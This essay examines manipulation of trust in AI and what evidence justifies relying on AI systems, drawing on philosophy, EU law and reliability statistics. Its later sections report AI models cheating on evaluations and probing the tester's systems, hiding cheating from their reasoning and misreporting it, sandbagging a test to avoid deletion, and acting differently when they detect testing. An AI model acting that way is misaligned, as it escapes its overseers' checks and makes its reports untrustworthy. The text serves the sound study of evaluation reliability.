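Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own ideals. This is modelled on lying, since people lie when they say what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. So whether the greeting is manipulative depends on what the company's managers think. If they believe users reject too many good answers, they are trying to correct a mistake, which Noggle would call "non-rational counselling". If they think users already accept too much, the managers are manipulating them.

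Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion is not manipulating anyone. This makes Noggle's account too lenient towards companies, which have good commercial reasons to believe in their products. A sales team that has never looked at its product's error rates can be sincere. Noggle can still criticise the team on other grounds, such as negligence, but outsiders would struggle to find out what the team believed. Noggle doubts that blame and punishment can do much about manipulation, because it is hard to know what other people intend.

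### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's account of manipulation focuses on how the influencer chose the method. According to Klenk, people manipulate someone when they try to get her to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons she has for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but changed the term to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

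Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users messages reminding them to be mindful. The messages are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them regardless of whether the messages revealed any reasons for being mindful. That would be the case if the designers only wanted people to open the app more often.

The company with the chatbot kept the greeting because acceptance rose. The company would have kept it whether or not a user's name told her anything about the accuracy of the answers, so it was manipulating her. This is true even if the managers sincerely think the chatbot is excellent, and even if they publish the trial.

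Klenk admits that much ordinary selling counts as manipulation by this definition, but says that manipulation is not always wrong. Parents, for example, often manage small children without appealing to reasons the children could understand.

The account can also cover systems that nobody designed to manipulate. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* extends it to any influence that is not accidental, including the influence of recommender systems and generative AI. The evidence that a system's influence is not accidental is what the system optimises for. A chatbot trained on users' ratings, for example, optimises for their approval, whether or not its answers are right.

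Klenk's definition is the most useful of these for judging a company, because companies keep records of why they chose a design but not of whether they were sincere. But it covers so much harmless behaviour that meeting it is not enough to show that a company did wrong. Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether online manipulation reduces autonomy. A more measurable harm of raising confidence in AI is that people act on wrong answers they would otherwise have checked.

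### Why anyone should raise confidence

Too little trust also harms people. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that unwarranted distrust can mean giving up an accurate diagnostic tool. Suppose some doctors and a tool disagree about 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the tool is right about 700 of them. The doctors can't tell which 700, and they follow the tool 30% of the time. On average, they will be right 420 times (30% of 700 plus 70% of 300). If they always followed the tool, they would be right 700 times, so their distrust leads to an average of 280 more wrong diagnoses.

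Showing people the evidence may not help, because some distrust has nothing to do with evidence. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the hypothetical example of someone who rejects a trustworthy system because he believes in an antisemitic conspiracy and the head of the company is Jewish. Seeing the system's error rates is unlikely to change his mind. More commonly, doctors are too busy to read the evaluation.

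It may therefore be legitimate to present evidence in a way that people will notice. Noggle argues that describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulative if the aim is for the listener to give their suffering its proper weight. A hospital could likewise tell its doctors about a patient whose fracture they missed and the tool caught, if the story is typical of the tool's results.

Another argument for raising confidence comes from therapeutic trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car in the hope of making him more responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations of how this works. Pettit thinks being trusted shows people that others hold them in esteem, which they then want to keep. McGeer thinks people can come to see themselves differently because of the hope others place in them. Hieronymi doubts that this is trust in the full sense, and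 the teenager could fairly complain that his parents don't really believe in him. But *Trusting in order to inspire trustworthiness* (2020) examines the supposed examples and accepts that some are genuine.

A chatbot does not seem to want esteem as a teenager does, and the decorator's confidence can affect it only through what she types or how she rates its answers. A company would have a good reason to encourage trust if that made its chatbot more reliable, but her ratings may make it less reliable. If she gives a thumbs-up to a wrong figure because she trusts the chatbot, and the company trains on her rating, the training rewards the error.

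The argument applies better to the people who make the system. Engineers may well take more care if they know that a hospital is counting on them. But on Pettit's explanation, they must also stand to lose the hospital's esteem if they fail, so somebody has to find out about the failures. If nobody does, a company could respond to its customers' trust by spending less on testing.

Even where therapeutic trust works, it is a poor argument for raising users' confidence. The parents know the teenager may damage the car and choose to take the risk. A hospital could do something similar by giving a new developer a small, closely watched trial. But a company that makes its users feel sure of an unproven product exposes them to a risk they don't know they are taking.

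### Good and bad trust cues

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, set out what makes it appropriate to show users a trust cue, meaning anything they perceive that affects how trustworthy the system seems. A cue is warranted if it meets three conditions:

- **Truthfulness:** the developer uses it truthfully, without intending to deceive.
- **Relevance:** it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, such as its ability, the good intentions behind it or the soundness of its process.
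- **Calibration:** it leads the intended users to trust that aspect of the system about as much as they should.

Researchers can check calibration with the causal test. Since this takes a lot of resources, Liao and Sundar offer a rule of thumb. A cue will probably calibrate trust if users are able and motivated to examine it carefully, or if it doesn't trigger a misleading mental shortcut. One such shortcut is assuming that a system is capable because it can explain itself.

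Some mental shortcuts are useful. People's first impressions tend to anchor their later judgements, so Liao and Sundar suggest showing performance information when someone first uses a system. A shortcut can be sound for one person and misleading for another. An experienced doctor has some evidence that an AI is good when it agrees with her diagnosis, but a patient learns much less about the AI when it agrees with his guess about what is wrong with him.

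To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as thorough documentation or certification by an established review board. They borrow the idea from evolutionary theories of signalling, in which a signal is reliable because an animal that lacked the advertised quality could not produce it. But they count any investment by the developer as an expense, even if a developer with a bad system could make the same investment. A rich company with a bad model can easily afford a beautiful interface. Liao and Sundar also class a user-friendly display of explanations as more expensive than an accuracy figure, yet in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people agree with wrong answers more often. A reliable cue must be more expensive, or impossible, to get for a company whose system is bad. An honest certification meets this condition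 because bad systems fail the review.

The philosopher Giacomo Zanotti, who earlier helped defend the phrase "trustworthy AI", argues that responsible design should not aim at people's actual trust. His reason, according to the abstract in OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, is that trust depends on many contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with whether a system is trustworthy. Research on websites supports him. Liao and Sundar cite a survey in which 2,500 people judged the credibility of websites and mentioned the look of a site's design more often than any other feature. A team with a target for user trust could therefore meet it by improving the system's visual design. Kara, writing for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, also complains that trust has become a problem of user experience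 instead of ethics or governance.

Designers could reply that they can't avoid affecting trust, since every chatbot must have some tone. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, make a similar argument. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die.

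A company has to choose some tone for its chatbot, but it doesn't have to choose the one that makes people accept the most answers. In an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The company could choose the tone that helps people reject wrong answers, or the one they find easiest to understand.

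Zanotti seems right that trust is a bad target, but designers shouldn't ignore it, because a good system doesn't help anyone if people won't use it. They need to measure trust alongside accuracy, and treat a rise in trust as a success only when people had been trusting the system too little.

### A practical test

Liao and Sundar's conditions already give designers a way to judge a particular trust cue, and Klenk's question about Headspace is a way to judge why someone chose it. Combining these with the other accounts gives a broader test. It consists of five questions about a message, where "message" includes a tone of voice or the look of a screen:

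1. Is it true, and complete enough not to mislead?
2. Does it work by giving people evidence about the system?
3. Would it still work if people knew why the company had chosen it?
4. Would the company withdraw it if the system got worse?
5. Can people refuse, without paying a penalty for it?

Asking whether a claim is complete as well as true identifies cases like the charity that doesn't mention its overheads. The question about evidence comes from Klenk and from Liao and Sundar's relevance condition. Asking about disclosure reveals hidden influence and resembles Baier's test of whether trust would survive if people knew what the other party was relying on. The withdrawal question applies the causal definition of warranted trust to the company's conduct.

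People need to be able to refuse because some manipulation works through pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who doesn't lie to her patient or hide anything from him, but makes it clear that she will be upset if he doesn't take a drug. He takes it because of this pressure, without being convinced that he should.

A message that is false or seriously misleading fails whatever the other answers are. Otherwise, one bad answer is not decisive. For example, a polite greeting gives no evidence of accuracy, but usually nobody minds. The case against a message is much stronger if it gives no evidence, the company chose it to make people rely on the system more, and the company would keep it however bad the system became.

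### Four attempts to raise confidence

**Published results for doctors.** The hospital whose doctors follow an accurate tool only 30% of the time could show them how often the tool had been right when they disagreed with it. This would be legitimate if the results came from patients like theirs and included the cases where the tool does badly. The hospital could openly say, "We are showing you this because you are overruling the tool too often." If it updated the results every month, the doctors' confidence could fall as well as rise. It should break the results down by type of case, so that doctors learn when to follow the tool as well as how often. It should also leave doctors free to overrule the tool. If they had to justify every disagreement to a manager but no agreements, some would follow the tool to avoid having to explain themselves.

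Suppose a company gives its chatbot a warm personality because a trial showed that people then accept more of its answers. The personality might not involve any false statements, though a claim to care about the user would be one. But it gives no evidence of accuracy, and the company would have no reason to withdraw it if accuracy fell. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. Many users would also be annoyed to learn why the company chose the personality. So this is manipulation, and it is wrong if people rely on the chatbot for anything important.

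A company might have a better reason for giving its chatbot the same friendly personality. If shy users asked more follow-up questions when the chatbot was friendly, and so caught more of its mistakes, friendliness would help them judge its answers. The company would still need to check that they weren't also accepting more wrong answers. Liao and Sundar suggest making irrelevant cues less prominent while people are forming their first judgement of a system. A chatbot could start in a neutral tone and let users choose a warmer one later.

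Suppose a company tests its tax chatbot, and it gets 96% of textbook questions, 91% of employees' returns and 72% of self-employed people's returns right. The company advertises it as "96% accurate in tests", which is true but flattering.

With £100 to gain and £300 to lose, the decorator benefits on average from relying on the chatbot only if it is right more than 75% of the time. At 96% accuracy she would gain £84 on average (£96 − £12). But she is self-employed, so the accuracy that applies to her is 72%, and she will lose £12 on average (£72 − £84). The advertisement works only because it leaves out a number the company has. The decorator has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, and by Noggle's account this is as manipulative as the charity's silence about its overheads.

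Advertising only the best result misleads people even when all the tests measure the same thing. If a chatbot's true accuracy is 85% and a company tests it on ten different sets of 100 questions, the highest score will be about 90% by luck alone. An honest company would publish every test it ran, or decide before testing which result it would advertise.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first. After an update, the system starts missing heart attacks, and the staff stop trusting it. Their confidence fell because the system got worse, as warranted trust should. If the developer responds with posters that read "Patient safety is our first priority", it is trying to restore confidence that the staff were right to lose.

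The developer could instead explain what went wrong, how many patients it affected, what has changed and how the repaired system did in tests on the cases it had missed. This might restore less confidence than the posters at first, but the staff would have reasons for whatever confidence they regained. If the developer booked the posters before its engineers had found the fault, it would have run them whether or not the repair worked. The hospital should also be able to go back to its old procedure while the staff make up their minds.

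### The right confidence for the wrong reason

The hardest case is a message that gives no evidence but brings people's confidence to the correct level. Suppose the hospital shows its doctors the diagnostic tool's results and the doctors ignore them. The developer then gives the tool the calm voice of a senior consultant, and the doctors start following it whenever it disagrees with them. They are now right on 700 of the 1,000 disputed diagnoses instead of 420.

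If the developer sincerely thinks the doctors ought to follow the tool, Noggle would probably not call this manipulation, since the voice moves them towards the ideal. Klenk would, because the voice reveals no reason to follow the tool. Massimo Renzo would too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, people can be manipulated into doing what they have good reason to do if the manipulator gets them to do it for the wrong reason.

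*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains why trusting for the wrong reason matters. A patient might trust an excellent doctor only because the doctor is a distant friend of his sister-in-law, or trust an excellent AI system only because it is convenient. He gets good treatment in both cases, but someone who trusts for such reasons will probably trust a bad doctor or a bad system too.

In the doctors' example, suppose an update damages the tool so that it is right about only 300 of the 1,000 disputed diagnoses. Doctors who still follow the voice every time will be right 300 times. If they had gone on following the tool only 30% of the time, they would have been right 580 times (30% of 300 plus 70% of 700). The voice now leads to 280 fewer correct diagnoses, the same number it added while the tool was good. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how long the damage goes unnoticed,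 and doctors who always agree with the tool are unlikely to notice quickly.

Even so, 280 patients are a lot to give up so that doctors can have better reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision not to go back to an abusive partner. He seems justified, but it would have been better to find another way. The consultant's voice might be similarly justified if the hospital has really tried to get its doctors to look at the evidence, tells them what the voice is for, and has someone else checking the tool's accuracy who can switch the voice off.

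It is usually better to turn the cue into evidence. The hospital could have an outside body test the tool every month and let it display a green badge only while its accuracy stays above a published level. Busy doctors could then rely on a glance at the badge, much as they would have relied on the voice, but the badge would disappear if the tool's accuracy fell too far. More generally, Liao and Sundar recommend that designers find out what shortcuts people naturally take and make those shortcuts more reliable.

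### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
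- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

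The Act does not define "manipulative", so it leaves the philosophers' disagreement open. Its reference to subliminal techniques fits the idea of hidden influence, and its reference to deception fits Noggle's. Under its preamble, a company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines add that a system may count as manipulative even if nobody designed it to be, for example because it learned to exploit human feedback during training. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore fall under the ban if it did enough damage.

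The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what companies do to raise users' confidence. Greeting users by name is very unlikely to be illegal, even though it makes them accept five more answers in every hundred. A friendly persona on a tax chatbot is probably legal too, unless users' losses are serious. The same persona on a medical chatbot might be illegal if it persuaded people with chest pains to stay at home.

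Article 5 also applies to techniques that an AI system uses, whereas the flattering accuracy figure and the patient-safety posters are a company's messages about its system. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A consumer misled by the 96% figure would do better to rely on the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, which forbids misleading omissions as well as false claims.

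Where the ban does apply, a regulator has to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made. This is hard to prove for one person, who may have accepted a wrong answer for many reasons. It is easier to prove for a large group if the company has run a trial like the one with the greeting, because the users without the greeting show what the others would probably have done without it.

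## Evidence that would justify relying on an AI system

A trial like the one with the greeting can help a regulator prove what made users accept more answers. The decorator needs evidence about whether the chatbot's answers are right often enough for her to rely on them. Manzini and colleagues would have her look to the chatbot's design, its developer and outside bodies. But evidence from any source supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. A company's statement that it tests its chatbot rigorously is very weak evidence, because a company with a bad chatbot would publish the same statement.

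### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a hospital is considering a diagnostic system that has a 50% chance of being sound, meaning accurate enough for the hospital's patients. The system passes a test that 95% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones pass. Of 200 such systems, 100 would be sound and 95 of those would pass, along with 20 of the 100 unsound ones. So 95 of the 115 systems that pass would be sound, which raises the chance that this one is sound to about 83%.

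If the test were easier and 90% of unsound systems passed it, 185 of the 200 systems would pass, and the chance that a passing system was sound would be 95 in 185, or 51%. The hospital would have learned almost nothing from the result, even though the system did just as well.

Both results follow from Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds is

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of sound systems that pass ÷ share of unsound systems that pass).

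The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 4.75 for the harder test and about 1.06 for the easier one. Developers tend to publish how well a good system does, which concerns only the numerator. Estimating the denominator requires giving the test to bad systems. Testers can make some by damaging copies of a good one, much as Jacovi and colleagues propose secretly cutting a chatbot's accuracy to see whether its users notice. Trust based on a system's performance, which they call extrinsic trust, deserves no more weight than this ratio justifies.

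The starting odds matter too. If only one system in ten is sound, passing the harder test raises the chance that a system is sound to just 35%. Passing a second test of the same quality would raise the chance that the hospital's system is sound from 83% to 96%, but only if unsound systems that passed the first test are no more likely than other unsound systems to pass the second. Two tests by the same team may well miss the same faults, in which case the second pass adds little evidence.

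### Track records and benchmarks

A long record of correct answers is good evidence if the new cases resemble the old ones. The software engineers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. An operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability at the second site from its reliability at the first. A tax chatbot with an excellent record up to April may start making mistakes when a new tax year brings new allowances. Even before then, a self-employed decorator's tax return is a change of environment if the chatbot's record comes mostly from employees.

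A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks make it easy to compare systems, but the tasks may be unlike the user's. An exam question about tax includes every relevant fact, whereas a decorator asking about her own tax may not think to mention that she also has a Saturday job.

A benchmark's questions and answers may also leak into the text that language models learn from, much of which comes from the web. Suppose two models have each memorised the answers to 40% of a benchmark's questions. The one that would get 95% of fresh questions right scores 97%, and the one that would get only half of them right scores 70%. The leak shrinks the gap between them from 45 points to 27.

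Models that can take actions sometimes look for the answers during a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models hacking tasks in which they must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the software that ran the test. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

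AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its published results, and it knows of no case that the review missed. A tester who recorded only the final scores couldn't do this check.

### Attacks, explanations and self-reports

In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make a system fail. This finds weak points better than a fixed list of questions does, and a serious failure is strong evidence no matter who finds it. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because its weight depends on how likely the testers were to find a serious flaw if there was one, and usually nobody knows this even roughly. If the chance that the system has no serious flaws is put at 50% before testing, a search that finds nothing raises it to 91% when testers would catch such a flaw nine times in ten, but only to 53% when they would catch it one time in ten.

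*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI later reported that neither of two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, attempted sabotage spontaneously. It called this encouraging but not sufficient, partly because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Tests of ordinary software can also miss rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers can estimate what share of flaws they find by planting some and having colleagues look for them, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

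Explanations are useful evidence about a system only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe the process that produced the answer. A chatbot can reach a figure one way and then present a derivation it never used. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and this seems more promising than an explanation given afterwards. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Signs of cheating in a chain of thought are therefore good evidence that something went wrong, but their absence is only weak evidence that nothing did.

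Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes internally. For example, they might train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the pattern that appears when a model represents its situation as a test. Hiding such a pattern may be harder for a model than omitting a sentence from its reasoning. But a probe's output may also be unfaithful to what the model computes. Because the probe learns from examples, it may detect something that merely accompanied the pattern in those examples, such as the stilted wording of test questions.

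A model's statements about itself are usually the weakest evidence. If the decorator's chatbot tells her that it has checked a figure against the official guidance, a chatbot that had checked nothing might well write the same. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. An admission is stronger evidence than an assurance. If the chatbot volunteers that it couldn't find the current allowance, she has a good reason to look it up.

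### Failures too rare to test for

Even honest tests on realistic cases cannot support some claims, because the number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which is about 5% when pn is 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure give a bound of 1%. One failure in the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

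The approximation is poor when n is small, but the exact formula still works. If the decorator checks five answers and all are right, she can rule out only error rates above 45%. To show that the chatbot meets her 75% accuracy threshold, she would need eleven right answers in a row. Checking them would take perhaps two evenings, so users can test claims of ordinary accuracy themselves.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95% confidence" here means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. That chance also depends on how likely high rates were to begin with, just as the hospital's 83% depended on starting from even odds.

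Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with far lower failure rates. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. To support a claim of that rate by testing alone, an engineer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

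Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers have to run the program for a long time again to become confident that it hasn't.

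As a rough guide, if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n will also have none is about half. A system that has handled 1,000 cases without a failure therefore gives reasonable grounds for relying on it for the next 50, but poor grounds for expecting it to handle the next 100,000 without one.

Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so engineers can now simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps, but say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are trustworthy. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

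Another way to support a claim of a low failure rate is to combine test results with earlier knowledge. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* describes a conservative Bayesian approach in which an assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Of all the starting assumptions that fit this belief, the assessor then uses the one that gives the claim the least support. This is a sensible guard against overconfidence. But when the claimed rate is far below what the tests could reveal, most of the support has to come from the assessor's initial belief.

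The same arithmetic applies to chatbots because so many people use them. If a chatbot answers ten million medical questions a day and gives dangerous advice once in a million answers, it does so about ten times a day. To support even that rate, testers would need three million varied, carefully marked answers without a dangerous one. Littlewood and Strigini give three options for such cases: declining to use the system, using it while admitting that confidence in its safety is limited, or openly setting a less demanding requirement, which makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk.

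### Systems that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while a test was running. A language model can do something similar without being programmed to. The ability to detect when it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, seems to improve as a model gets better at working out what is going on in general.

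Evaluation awareness, in which a model considers whether it is being tested, has become common. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes more generally that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

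Anthropic found a lower but still large figure with a stricter measure. An investigator used tools for reading a model's internal states, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped something the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the judge found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

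Awareness of being tested weakens good results as evidence because it raises the share of unsound systems that pass. Only 20% of unsound systems pass the hospital's harder test. Suppose that unsound systems recognise the test 80% of the time, and that when they do, they behave well enough to pass as often as sound ones. Their overall pass rate rises to 80%, and the same score on the same test leaves the hospital 54% sure that the system is sound, instead of 83%. Awareness doesn't itself show that a system is unsound, because a sound system can recognise a test and still behave as it always does.

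Experiments suggest that a model's thoughts about being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed its thoughts about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed only the reasoning, this is much better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

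Models can also deliberately do worse on tests. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes a chemistry test that came with a hidden note stating that models with high scores would be deleted. o3 worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing set of answers. Tests of dangerous abilities can therefore understate what a model can do.

In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. Perhaps a model pushes past an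 obstacle meant to test its caution because it treats the test as one of persistence.

This may explain an apparently conflicting result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate hardly changed. The line revealed both that the task was a test and roughly what the test was for. peralice calls the work tentative, and it used one deliberately obvious trap.

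So test results can be too flattering or too harsh, and a tester often can't tell which. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle it. In AISI tests that O'Brien cites, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it had noticed in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research argues that outside testers need access to models' internal states so they can detect unspoken awareness of being tested and suppress it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from that access, but the o3 experiment supports its argument because nobody could have run it by only asking questions and reading answers. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a more direct check, but it is possible only once people are using the system.

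### Evidence about last month's version

Even excellent evidence applies only to the version of an AI system that was tested. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority and did well in its certification tests. An outbreak of respiratory disease then brings in far more older patients than the system's training data had prepared it for. For about a month, the provider retrains the system overnight on new data, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions, while the hospital's engineers make further changes. Its accuracy stays the same, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many of the doctors disagree because its explanations for different patients have started to look alike.

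The doctors have a point, because a stable average can hide a change that matters. Suppose the decorator's chatbot gets 90 of 100 test questions right both before and after an update, and 20 of the 100 concern self-employed people. The old version got 18 of those 20 right. The new version gets only 13 right, but it answers five more of the employees' questions correctly. Accuracy on questions like hers has fallen from 90% to 65%, below her threshold.

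*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains why users find it hard to notice when an update changes how reliable an AI system is. Over months they learn when the system is reliable and where it is weak, and an update can make this knowledge wrong without any visible sign. The paper proposes that providers track a system against stated requirements and tell users when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on it. Announcing every update would overwhelm users with trivial notices, while refusing all updates would soon leave a system such as a tax chatbot out of date. The EU's AI Act already requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but many smaller changes that alter what users should expect do not count as one.

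Evidence gathered before an update can sometimes support claims about the updated system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using a vehicle's record of safe operation in this way. One of them assumes that the change was an improvement, which is often in doubt. Without such an assumption, testers have to start again from zero after each update. A team that can check 3,000 answers between updates will then never be able to show an error rate below about one in 1,000, however many years it keeps testing.

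### Reliable methods without insight

Outside evidence can fail in many ways, but Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, think it asks too much to say that people should rely only on systems they understand. They discuss computer simulations, which take so many steps that no human could follow and check them all. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of any large simulation.

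Durán and Formanek's alternative is computational reliabilism, which adapts a theory of justification by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if it was a lucky cup from a bad one. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are likewise justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, and that researchers can have grounds for thinking the simulation reliable without seeing every step.

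Durán and Formanek name four sources of such grounds:

- **Verification and validation:** checking that the program correctly implements the mathematical model behind it, and that its results match measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis:** checking whether differently built models give the same result.
- **History:** the record of past successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the field, which they consider weak by itself.

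Goldman's theory requires the process to be reliable but does not require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a method of verification must be able to give reasons for thinking that the method works.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the reliabilist theory to algorithms in general and contrasts it with the view that people need to see how algorithms work. Its example is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. It argues that, on the transparency view, access to the algorithm's workings would justify believing its verdicts, while a reliabilist would look at the methods and expertise behind it and find it unreliable. That seems a fair criticism of anyone who thinks transparency is enough, but a critic could answer that seeing how such an algorithm works is often the quickest way to find out that it is bad.

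Durán and Formanek concede two gaps in their account. If each method needs support from another reliable method, the chain must end somewhere, and they do not say where. This is an old problem for theories of justification generally, so it hardly counts against theirs. They also have no measure of how much reliability each source provides. This gap matters more in practice, because a hospital can collect all four kinds of evidence without knowing when it has enough.

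The theory also applies less well to chatbots than to simulations. Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as the most secure source, but verification requires a mathematical model to compare the program with, and no such model exists for good tax advice. Validation is still possible, with all the difficulties of benchmarks. Robustness analysis depends on models that differ in relevant ways. In their example, one epidemic model represents individual Italians and the other represents whole populations and the travel between them, so agreement between the two is informative. Two chatbots trained on much the same web pages may agree because they learned the same mistake.

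Another difficulty, which epistemologists call the generality problem, is deciding which process has to be reliable. The decorator's chatbot might be reliable at answering questions in general, less reliable on tax questions, and bad at working out the cost of a home office. An explicit contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, settles which process she should care about, but she then needs evidence about that process rather than a broader one.

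*Beyond transparency* defines a person as justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. By that definition, the decorator was justified if her chatbot is reliable, even though she never checked it. Some philosophers accept this consequence, but it is odd when the question is what she ought to do, because she can't act on a fact she has no way of knowing. Durán and Formanek's earlier version does better because it requires someone to have reasons, though that person is a researcher rather than a user like her.

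### What a lay user can go by

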